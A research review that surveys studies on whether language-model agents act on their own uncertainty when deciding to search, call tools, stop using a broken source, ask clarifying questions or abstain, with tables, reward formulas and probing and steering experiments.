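Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, ran this test on five commercial products with their vendors' own search tools. Half of the 400 multiple-choice questions were about articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, dates that were after the models' training as far as the researchers knew. The other half were about general knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question had a "not enough information" option.

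GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 others. Call's chimpanzees were less selective, often looking even after they had watched the food being hidden. Mistral Small searched on just 20% of the news questions, although it was right on 38 of the 39 for which it did search. On 90 of the 152 for which it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" even though it had a search tool, so it seems to have detected that it lacked the answer without trying to find it. A general habit of abstaining is an unlikely explanation, because without the tool no product abstained on more than 0.5% of the general-knowledge questions.

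The wording of the questions may partly explain the other two products' success. A year, or a word such as "recent" or "latest", appeared in 117 of the news questions but only one of the other questions.

| Product | Searched: general knowledge | Searched: news, with a time cue | Searched: news, no time cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

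Pathirage and Srijomkwan also calculated a net score, which is roughly the share of news questions on which a product searched and answered correctly, minus the share on which it should have searched but did not. For GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, the score was about 0.84 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 on those without. However, the two figures come from different questions, and the ones without a cue may have been easier to answer from memory. Asking each question with and without the cue would show how much the cue matters.

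Time cues can't be the only trigger for searching, since both products searched on about four in five of the news questions without them. But news questions also tend to ask for exact prices or name obscure products, and those details could also trigger a search.

The study has several flaws, most of which the researchers found themselves. Because of a coding error, GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to search only for current or obscure facts. Mistral Small did, which may explain some of the difference between them. Grok's instructions included a stray sentence about invoices. The software recorded a search on every Gemini 2.5 Flash run, whether or not the model searched, and nobody verified the search records for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some answer keys were wrong, and the study ran each question only once. Without the search tool, the products were right on 69% to 79% of the news questions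 they chose to answer, so some of these questions did not require a search. These problems make comparisons between vendors unreliable, but they can hardly explain a jump from 1% to 90% within one product.

### Old facts with dates attached

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two sets of questions. The first set had 783 questions that mentioned a date but concerned facts from before May 2024, which the models had already learned. The second had 288 questions about the present, such as who runs a company now. The answers to these had changed since the models were trained.

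The models searched on 88% to 94% of the questions about the present, but also on 77% to 87% of those about the past. This could be because dates prompted searches regardless of what the models knew, or because the models didn't know many of the older facts.

Kale's results for the two smaller models can separate these explanations because he also ran the older questions with search turned off. GPT-5 mini could answer about 410 of them from memory. When it had the search tool, it searched on 60% of those and 97% of the ones it could not answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 75% and 95%. (The published figures for the two larger models are too inconsistent for the same calculation.) Every question contained a time reference, so that alone can't explain these differences. The models were also responding to something related to which questions they were likely to get wrong, perhaps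 their own uncertainty or perhaps the obscurity of the people and places involved.

The same version of GPT-5 mini searched on 1% of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's general-knowledge questions and on 60% of the dated questions it could answer. The dates may have prompted some of the extra searches. But the dated questions were also much harder, and a model that is unsure of a correct answer has good reason to check it, as Call's apes did after a delay.

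### How often is often enough?

Models differ widely in how readily they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model then rated the factual accuracy of each response on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Accuracy on those prompts, with search | Same prompts, search disabled | Accuracy where it chose not to search |
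|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Without search, each of the four models did worse on the prompts for which it had chosen to search than on the rest. All four therefore had some ability to identify the prompts they would answer badly, but Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT. Two agents can be unsure about the same questions but differ in how unsure they must be before they search. Claude's extra searching did not improve its factual accuracy, although it made its answers somewhat more complete.

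The vendor's instructions explain some of the variation in how often models search. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini the search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. With o4-mini's instructions, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 169 prompts instead of 140. Most of the difference between these two models therefore comes from the models themselves.

Some models' decisions to search hardly depend on whether searching would help. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. Llama-3.2-3B searched every time and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B never did, though for each of them a search would have improved the answer in more than half of the cases. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the items, but its average score was 0.85, the same as with no searches. Searching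 only on the 39% of items where it helped most would have raised the score to 0.94. No agent could quite reach that figure, because the researchers chose those items after seeing the results with and without search, and some of the gains were luck.

Searching can also be pointless because no answer exists. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, use the example of who will be president of the United States in 2075. An agent may be entirely uncertain about this, but no web page contains the answer. Across nine models, access to a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which the models correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. These searches resemble the capuchins' looks into bent tubes that could never show them the food. They are compatible with uncertainty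 about the answer, but they suggest that the agent does not estimate what it could learn from a search.

### Do the models "already know"?

The most direct claim that agents know when they need help comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They built When2Tool, a set of 18 simulated environments with tools such as a calculator, a document search and a program that runs code. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. The calculator tasks range from adding small numbers to multiplying numbers in the billions. The document tasks range from naming the capital of France to finding facts about invented organisations, which no model could have learned.

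Six open-weight models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, used the tools far too much by default. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Easy tasks made up a third of the main test and accounted for 34% of that model's calls and 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's, so task difficulty had almost no effect on how often these two models used tools. Telling the models that tools were expensive usually reduced the calls, but on hard tasks as well as easy ones.

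To find out whether the models had the information they needed, Sun and colleagues had each one attempt every task without tools and labelled the tasks it failed as needing a tool. They then recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, and trained a probe on 900 tasks to predict the label.

Sun and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. On new tasks, the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96. They conclude that the models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it.

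Much of this has a simpler explanation. The prompt shows whether a task involves twelve-digit numbers or an unfamiliar cipher, and the model's activations are bound to carry that information. A probe could use it to predict failure even if the model made no assessment of its own chances.

Difficulty level alone partly predicts whether Qwen3-14B can solve a task without tools. The model solved 78% of easy tasks, 58% of medium ones and 15% of hard ones, so a score based only on level would have an AUROC of about 0.78. The probe scored 0.96 overall and at least 0.91 within each level. But each level in the main test mixes 15 kinds of task. One kind of easy task asks for the capital of France, while another asks for the MD5 hash of a common word, a 32-character string the model would have to have memorised. A probe that recognised the kind of task and its level might score very well without any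 information about how this model would do on a particular question.

As a control, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe for Qwen3-4B only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and used each probe to decide when the model should call a tool. At similar numbers of calls, accuracy was 84.8% with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. At other settings, neither probe was clearly better. The researchers acknowledge that the original probe may still rely on surface cues to difficulty.

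They also trained probes on three of the five environments in each category and got results comparable to the original ones. But the test included those three environments, which makes the results weaker evidence that the probes generalize. When they moved the Qwen3-4B probe to six ordinary sets of factual questions, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to between 0.67 and 0.80. These scores are still well above chance, so part of the signal is general. The drop suggests that the wide range of tasks in When2Tool made prediction easier.

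*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* gives a similar impression using a method that needs no training. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question and combine the probability of "Yes" across its layers and the last tokens of the prompt. For the small model Phi-3, this gave an AUROC of about 0.65 on trivia questions and 0.61 on science questions. An untrained method should do worse than a trained probe, but these questions also lack the obvious contrast in difficulty between 20 + 20 and a product of two numbers in the billions.

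Better controls would hold the task fixed and vary the model's knowledge:

- Researchers could test the probe within a single kind of task at a single level, where the type and difficulty give little away.
- They could try to predict one model's failures from another model's activations. If that worked equally well, the probe would be reading the task.
- They could teach a model some of the invented facts and ask about them again. The question would be the same as before, so a probe that reads the model's own uncertainty should now give it a lower score.

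Even a probe that passed all these tests would not establish represented uncertainty, because represented uncertainty has to guide what the agent does. Sun and colleagues describe information that the models have but fail to use. To fix this, they start the model's reply with a sentence chosen by the probe, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by only 1.7 points. The improvement is useful, but the probe made the decision. The experiment didn't change the activations themselves, so it can't show whether the model's own choices depend on the state that the probe reads.

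Wu and colleagues' probes predicted when a model needed help better than most of the models' own statements did, but they could not reliably predict whether a search would improve the answer. An agent needs both estimates to decide whether to search. When gpt-oss-120b needed little help, searching made 32% of its answers worse.

### Useless results and the decision to stop

An agent may also have to decide when to give up on a source. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a small collection of documents and up to eight actions to answer questions that each required two facts. In some runs the search tool broke without warning and returned unrelated paragraphs. The researchers asked for a verdict on each result in a copy of the conversation, so that asking could not influence what the agent did next.

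The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most agents kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When forced to answer, it got 114 right.

The open-weight agents often wrote in their own reasoning that a result was useless, but went on searching anyway. These remarks agreed with the separate verdicts 87% to 96% of the time. This makes it less plausible that the agents assessed the evidence only when asked, as the models in the button game may have done.

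Zhang and colleagues tested what stopping depended on by comparing histories of equal length that ended in a useless result. Either every result had been useless or an earlier one had helped. An agent that comes to expect less from a source should stop more often after an unbroken run of useless results. The four open-weight models in this comparison instead stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often after such a run. Some of this difference is sensible, since an agent that has found something useful has more to answer with. But in a separate analysis of the three smaller models, each further useless result did not make them more likely to answer.

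The original instructions did not mention the limit of eight actions, so continuing to search may have seemed to carry no penalty. When the researchers stated the limit, the smaller models mostly waited until the last action to answer. When the limit was doubled to sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth and got no more answers right on the broken source. Deducting 0.05 points per search, when a correct answer earned 1 point, did not make them stop earlier. This is a clear failure to take the penalty into account, because after five useless results, answering succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing to search succeeded at most 7% of the time.

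Some agents were less rigid. Two Qwen3 models that had a backup search tool switched to it after the first useless result, and Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, without any prompting. The other agents are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may behave more like Sonnet 5.

### How a reward can teach a habit

Training offers a plausible reason for much of this unnecessary searching. Suppose an agent has probability *m* of answering correctly from memory and probability *s* of answering correctly after a search. If training rewards only the final answer, with 1 point when it is correct, searching is better whenever

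*s* > *m*

If searches lead to the right answer 97% of the time and memory never does better than 95%, the agent should search on every question. It gains nothing by keeping track of *m*, so a fixed habit earns as much reward as a careful estimate. With a price *c* for each search and a bonus *b* for using the tool, the condition becomes

*s* − *m* > *c* − *b*

With a search penalty of 0.1 and no bonus, the agent should search only when *m* is below 87%, so estimating *m* now helps it earn more reward. With a search bonus of 0.05 and no penalty, it should search even when it is certain of the answer, because 0.97 + 0.05 is more than 1. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, since none of these studies trained an agent with such a bonus. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent represents uncertainty either. If the word "latest" marks most of the questions that memory can't answer, a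 rule based on that word will earn nearly as much reward as an estimate of *m*.

Xie and colleagues similarly link rewards for final answers to wasted effort. o4-mini used almost three times as many tokens per correct response at high reasoning effort as at low effort, but its overall accuracy was no better (60.0% against 60.4%). The agents Zhang and colleagues tested included Search-R1, which learned to search through rewards for correct answers. It too largely failed to stop searching when the results were useless.

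Training a model on good examples may not be enough to stop it from making unnecessary tool calls. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples in which it answered directly whenever it could and used a tool otherwise. Its tool calls per task then rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00.

In *MetaRAG*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead reward an agent for acting on its own estimate of whether it can answer. At each step of training, they ask the model whether it can answer the question confidently and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The model gets a small bonus for answering after a "Yes" or searching after a "No", but only if its final answer is correct. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the bonus cut the average number of searches from 2.14 to 1.60, while accuracy barely changed (41.7%, compared with 41.9% without the bonus).

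This kind of training could create the link between uncertainty and action that the other agents seem to lack. The agreement may also be partly superficial. The same weights produce the estimate and the action, so training might make them agree by moving the estimate towards whatever the model was going to do. One could test this by giving the trained agent a fact it lacked and checking whether the "Yes" becomes more likely and the search less likely on that question alone.

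## Do models ask clarifying questions because they are unsure what is wanted?

When a request leaves out something only the user knows, such as which shirt a customer has in mind, an agent can't find the answer by searching the web and has to ask or guess. Asking well takes two abilities. The agent has to know when to ask, questioning underspecified requests and proceeding with clear ones, as the test of selectivity requires. It also has to know which fact is missing and ask for it, as the test of targeting requires. An agent can have one ability without the other. It may notice that something is missing but ask only "Could you provide more context?", or it may ask every customer for a size, including those who have already given it.

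### Battleship with questions

The most detailed evidence on what models ask comes from *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), which used a cooperative version of the board game Battleship on an 8-by-8 grid. One player, the Captain, sees only the uncovered tiles and tries to sink the hidden ships in as few shots as possible. The other, the Spotter, sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no. The Captain can ask up to 15 questions in ordinary language and take up to 40 shots. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Three language models then played the Captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

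To score a question, a language model translates it into a short Python program that takes a board and returns yes or no. The researchers' software draws many boards that fit the uncovered tiles, gives less weight to those that conflict with earlier answers, and runs the program on each. If boards with a combined weight of *p* return yes, the question's expected information gain is

*h*(0.1 + 0.8*p*) − *h*(0.1)

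bits, where *h* is again the entropy of a yes-or-no event and 0.1 is the chance that the Spotter answers wrongly. A question that splits the boards evenly gains 0.53 bits, which is the maximum. One that would get a yes on a tenth of the boards gains 0.21 bits, and one that would get the same answer on every board gains nothing.

In Battleship, 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's could reveal nothing. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions. A player working through a stock of standard questions would make this mistake, because the uncovered tiles answer more of those questions as the game goes on.

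GPT-5 and the human players asked about 8 questions per game, while the weaker models asked 14 or 15. A question doesn't use up a shot, so a Captain who is still unsure where the ships are loses nothing by asking, and a low count doesn't by itself show restraint. The timing of the questions is better evidence. Llama 4 Scout tended to use up its questions at the start, whereas people and GPT-5 kept some for later, when their shots had changed what was worth knowing.

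### Whose uncertainty picks the question?

Grand and colleagues then used the sampled boards to choose the question. The language model proposed up to ten questions, the software scored each one, and the Spotter received the one with the highest score. This cut the share of worthless questions to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 1.2% for GPT-4o. Across the models, it raised the expected information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, and the gain reached as much as 94% of the maximum.

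The sampler holds the uncertainty that guides the combined system's questions. Its weighted boards record which arrangements of ships are still possible, and code written by hand for this game updates them after every answer. The language model supplies the candidates and the translations. The system passes the test of targeting, but this is no more evidence that the language model represents uncertainty than success with a bandit algorithm wrapped around the model would be.

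The weaker models could evidently produce good questions, since the best of ten sampled proposals was often close to ideal. But they did not tend to prefer the questions that suited the current board.

The two weaker models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, also made little use of the answers. The researchers scored play from 0 to 1, combining the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found. Better questions raised each model's score by less than 0.03. When the researchers also used the sampled boards to choose shots and decide when to ask, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 for Llama 4 Scout and from 0.45 to 0.78 for GPT-4o, above GPT-5's 0.72. A Captain that kept its own running estimate of where the ships might be should have benefited from better answers without this help. But Llama 4 Scout may simply have misread the grid, since it answered only 62% of questions correctly as Spotter,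 when it could see the whole board.

GPT-5 did not play significantly better when the sampler chose its questions or shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that the model may already do something similar internally, which would also fit its well-aimed questions. But they infer this from the lack of improvement, and did not examine how GPT-5 arrived at its questions.

### Clear requests and incomplete ones

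A Captain always has something to ask about at the start of a game. Researchers need to test models on clear requests as well as incomplete ones to find out whether they know when to ask.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for agents that send messages, edit files and make bookings. The two versions of a task differ in one detail, which makes one of them unsafe or impossible to carry out as it stands. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the sound version and refuses or asks for clarification on the flawed one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that stops at random can't score above 25%.

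The 17 models completed 80.6% of the sound tasks on average and held back on 59.1% of the flawed ones. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Scores ranged from 34% to 69% when the flaw was a missing detail, and from 19% to 53% when the request could mean more than one action. Most models are therefore somewhat selective. The scores may overstate how often they ask, though, because refusals count as well as questions.

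The potential damage from a mistake also had little effect on how often the models held back. They held back on 58.5% of flawed tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of those that only called for a report. An agent that considered both its chance of error and the resulting damage should hold back more often on the first kind. However, the two groups contain different tasks, so this comparison is less controlled than Call's with grapes and carrots.

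In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from long office, programming and tool-use tasks and tested whether agents could manage without them. Agents could ask a simulated user for the missing details. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of trials when agents always failed without the detail, and in 58% when they could reliably infer it. It was slightly selective, but asked in most trials either way. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These rates exclude fully specified tasks. The instructions also warned every agent that information might be missing, and this warning probably raised the rates.

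The same study varied how disruptive a question would be to the user. Over 300 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as sitting there waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. The prompt also told the agent to interrupt the executive only to prevent a factual failure, so some of the drop comes from following that instruction. With fewer than half as many questions, the agent still kept about two-thirds of the benefit (16.7 percentage points of extra progress, compared with 25.6). The questions it dropped were less useful than average, as one would expect if it had weighed each question's usefulness against the disruption. But dropping second questions to the same user would have a similar effect, since a second answer usually adds less than the first.

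### Vague words or a real choice?

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. At every step, the agent had to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request left open, and ask a clarifying question if the rating was 0.5 or higher. Matsnev reports precision, recall and accuracy, from which readers can calculate how often each model asked about each kind of request.

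| Model | Shopping, underspecified | Shopping, clear | Household, underspecified | Household, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 26% | 48% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70% | 58% | 93% | 66% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 39% | 61% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 51% | 74% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 84% | 73% | 30% |

All five models were selective on the household tasks. On the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 was clearly selective, and two models asked more about the clear requests than the unclear ones.

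The wording may explain much of this. The underspecified household requests were phrased like "put a mug somewhere", where "somewhere" makes it obvious that the location is missing. The shopping requests lost their colours and materials but still read like things a customer might say. A model that reacts to words such as "somewhere" would therefore seem to ask selectively about household requests but not about shopping requests. The labels may also be partly responsible, since some customers don't mind what colour they get. The agents may have asked about clear shopping requests because they couldn't find a product that met a long list of requirements.

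Deleting details can also leave a sentence visibly broken. One of the office tasks in *LHAW* originally asked for cell values to be horizontally centred. After the deletion it read "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which most readers would notice is wrong. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague phrases instead of deleting them, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 19.2% of the office variants, compared with 29.6% for deletions. They think vague phrases lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions where a gap might have prompted a question. The figures measure success, not how often the model asked, but they suggest that a model notices a gap more easily when the sentence looks broken.

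Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of the wording and the situation separately. In their puzzle task, a person who can't see the pieces tells a model which of 24 to place. In a separate question, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant. As the instructions went from very detailed to vague, the entropy of these estimates rose from about 1.9 bits to 4.0, out of a possible 4.6, and the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. When other pieces could easily be confused with the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the entropy barely changed.

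An agent that is unsure which piece is meant should become less sure both when the language is vague and when more pieces fit it. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 apparently responded much more to vague language than to the number of pieces that fitted it. They may have overlooked the similar pieces, although it made little difference whether they saw pictures or read descriptions. The uncertainty they reported also had little effect on their behaviour. They asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, and usually went ahead even when their estimates were most spread out.

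A low rate of asking is not a fault in itself. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people don't commonly ask when language is ambiguous either. They tend to act first and then check that they got it right.

There is some evidence that models do ask because they are unsure what is wanted. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) had models pick out one of three coloured grids from a person's description, and told them to ask if they were uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked for clarification on 6% of the items in which the grids looked very different and 17% of those in which they were more alike. Without the option of asking, it had been right on 71% of the items it later asked about, compared with 91% overall. The items were hard because the grids were similar, so a reaction to vague words is a less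 obvious explanation here. It is still possible, because the person describing the target could see all three grids and may have chosen different words for the harder items.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked clarifying questions about roughly a quarter of the items, regardless of their difficulty. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. Many were like "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" Answers from a person did not improve the model's accuracy.

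### Paying a model to ask

Training might produce selective, well-aimed questions if prompting doesn't. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, worked mainly with questions about company accounts, such as one asking for the amount of an operating loss carryforward when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. They report that prompted models either ask every time or ask vaguely. The first problem is less serious than it sounds, because the prompt required a question before every answer. When a different prompt left the choice to Qwen2.5-7B, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. In the carryforward example, the prompted model vaguely asked for more context, the user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure.

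Their training method, CIGAsk, works as follows:

1. The model imitates about 1,300 example conversations. After this stage it still never asks.
2. It then attempts each training question five times, and can ask up to three clarifying questions per attempt. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the user meant.
3. The final answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on how far its words overlap with the correct answer.
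4. Each clarifying question earns a reward for usefulness. A reference model, which training leaves unchanged, gives the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply in the conversation and again without it. The reward is 0.3 × ln(*P*with / *P*without), within set limits.
5. A further reward depends on whether annotators had marked the original question as ambiguous. Asking about an ambiguous question earns 0.3. Failing to ask about one costs 0.3, and so does asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns nothing extra.
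6. Training makes the attempts that did better than the other four more likely in future.

Suppose a model asks a clarifying question, and the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%. The model earns 0.3 × ln 4 ≈ 0.42 for asking. The rewards for spotting the ambiguity and answering correctly bring its total to 1.72, before some rescaling. If it guesses correctly without asking, it earns 0.7. If the original question was clear, the model earns 1 for answering at once and 0.7 if it asks something pointless first.

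Li and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the added rewards.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, free to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | −0.2 |
| Rewarded for answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.5 |
| Answers and usefulness | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.8 |
| Answers and ambiguity labels | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.7 |
| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.8 |

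The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how well a model tells ambiguous questions from clear ones. The calculation assumes that the model asks for clarification whenever a noisy internal score passes a threshold. The estimate, which psychologists call *d*′, is the distance between the average scores for ambiguous and clear questions, in standard deviations. A model that is more willing to ask has a lower threshold and asks more about both kinds of question, but this doesn't change *d*′.

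The model clearly learned when to ask mostly from the labels. The usefulness reward mainly improved the questions it asked, since answers given after a clarifying question were better with the reward than without it. Only about one in six user questions was ambiguous, so even with the full method, roughly three in five of the trained model's clarifying questions went to users who had been clear.

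One explanation for this success is that the model already represented the question as having two possible answers, perhaps through something like the neurons that other researchers have linked to ambiguity, and training taught it to act on this. Another is that it learned a new rule, such as asking for the year whenever a question about accounts doesn't mention one. The first explanation can't be that training only made the model readier to ask, because the separation would then have stayed near 0.5. But training could have connected the decision to ask to a signal that had little influence on it before. The label reward would encourage either change, since it depends only on whether the model agrees with the annotators.

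Deleting the 2018 column from the table would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the question would keep its wording but have only one answer. A model that tracks the possible answers should then stop asking for the year, while one that looks for a missing date should keep asking. A model using a more complex rule, which also checks how many years the table covers, would stop asking too, so the test would have to include ambiguities unlike any in training.

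Li and colleagues tested their model on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not trained on, and it asked for clarification on 5.6% of one and 9.4% of the other. It therefore rarely asks on new material, but these rates don't show whether it picks out the ambiguous questions. The other two ambiguous datasets don't show this either, because the researchers trained the model afresh for them.

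A model can learn when to ask without labels that mark requests as ambiguous. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask the user questions on behalf of an agent doing customer-service tasks. The reward for a question is how much the reply raises the small model's own log-probability for the user's true goal, and not asking gets zero reward. The simulated user gives details only in answer to specific questions, so vague questions get little reward.

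After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task instead of 4.2, and the agent succeeded on 17.8% of tasks, compared with 15.4% without any questions. Although the model was trained only on retail tasks, success on airline tasks also rose, from 14.3% to 17.3%. There were 50 airline tasks, so this gain amounts to one or two more successes per run.

This reward is closer to represented uncertainty than a label is, because it depends on how the reply changes the model's own probabilities. But the training software computes it using a goal that is hidden from the model when it decides whether to ask. The model has to predict whether a reply will help, possibly from an estimate of what is still undetermined or from surface features of a failed tool call.

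A model can ask some good questions without such an estimate. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took 700 software bug reports with details removed and identified which kinds of missing information were associated with failure. Error messages ranked first, though the ranking was not statistically firm. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it for asking about the kinds that mattered most and for asking questions a user could answer. A coding agent fixed the same share of bugs (36.8%) with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, and the user answered 3.0 questions per report rather than 5.1. The reward favours asking for an error message because error messages are valuable on average. A model could earn much of it by asking for one whenever a report has none, without considering what might be wrong with the program.

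## Is there an uncertainty signal inside the model, and does it drive behaviour?

A model's questions rarely show whether it is responding to its own uncertainty or following a rule, so some researchers study its activations instead. They can train a probe to read a quantity from the activations, or change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. The usual way to change them is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs.

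### Reading a signal and changing it

The studies of tool use and button presses used probes to read uncertainty from the models' activations but did not change those activations, so they don't show whether the signal drives behaviour. Testing that would require changing the activations and checking whether behaviour changes, just as warming a thermostat by hand and seeing the boiler switch off shows that the boiler depends on the thermostat.

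In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) both read and altered the activations of gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The model's preference for one of the four possible moves becomes stronger as it reasons. From the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, the researchers could predict how settled this preference was, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 from information about the length of the reasoning alone. But when they added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations, the model switched to that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size.

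Changing the written reasoning had much more effect than steering the activations. Inserting one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct always switched its preference when the model was less than 70% settled, and did so 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% settled. Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the model ignores the activations they changed. Their probe measured how settled the model was, while the steering tried to change which move it preferred. Still, a high correlation was a poor guide to where an intervention would work.

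The same study shows why a probe's uncertainty should not be mistaken for the model's. Other probes estimated where the agent was in the grid, and their estimates became more spread out after the model had reasoned, most likely because the location had become harder for the probes to read. The agent has little reason to be unsure where it is, since the prompt shows the whole grid with coordinates. When the researchers asked the model directly about its surroundings, its answers became slightly more certain around the time it settled on a move.

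### What a convincing intervention needs

An internal signal represents uncertainty only if it varies with the evidence and guides action because it varies in that way. A good experiment would therefore find the signal's direction in the model's activations by varying the evidence, for instance by comparing prompts in which a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes with prompts in which one box is 95% likely to hold it. Comparing trials on which the agent looked with trials on which it didn't might instead find a tendency to look that is unrelated to the odds.

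Pushing along the direction should make the agent look more, and pushing the opposite way should make it look less. A random push of the same size should do neither. This comparison is needed because any large disturbance can change what a model does. The agent should also still be able to play the game. If it starts naming boxes that don't exist, the push has probably damaged something more basic than its uncertainty.

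An agent that has become less sure where the prize is should look more often, bet less on its first choice and state odds closer to even. It should still refuse to pay to look at an opaque box, because looking would reveal nothing. An agent that only had a stronger tendency to look would look more often without the other changes. No study of language models has yet shown this whole pattern, but several have shown parts of it.

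### Confidence and the decision to abstain

The most thorough study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), is about the decision to answer a question or abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, in an experiment with up to four phases.

In the first phase, the models had to answer and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer and rescaled it to roughly match how often such answers were right. This measure of confidence therefore can't reflect an inclination to abstain. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

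In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option for abstaining, and the prompt warned that some might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Kumaran and colleagues modelled its decisions as

*P*(abstain) = *σ*(*β*₀ + *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*D*)

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, *C* is the confidence from the first phase, and *D* is the share of 20 repeated runs in which GPT-4o answered that question correctly with the options in a different order. The threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain.

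With confidence as the only predictor, the estimates are *β*₀ = 2.75 and *β*₁ = −4.87. GPT-4o would then abstain 69% of the time at 40% confidence and 24% of the time at 80% confidence. The threshold is then about 56%, but the researchers report 77% from a version that also includes difficulty as a predictor, so the exact threshold is uncertain. In both versions, GPT-4o abstains less as its confidence rises.

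A model could also produce this pattern by recognising the kinds of question it tends to get wrong. To test this, the researchers added other predictors: the difficulty score, a measure of how well Wikipedia articles matched the question, and ten numbers summarising the question's wording and subject. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these.

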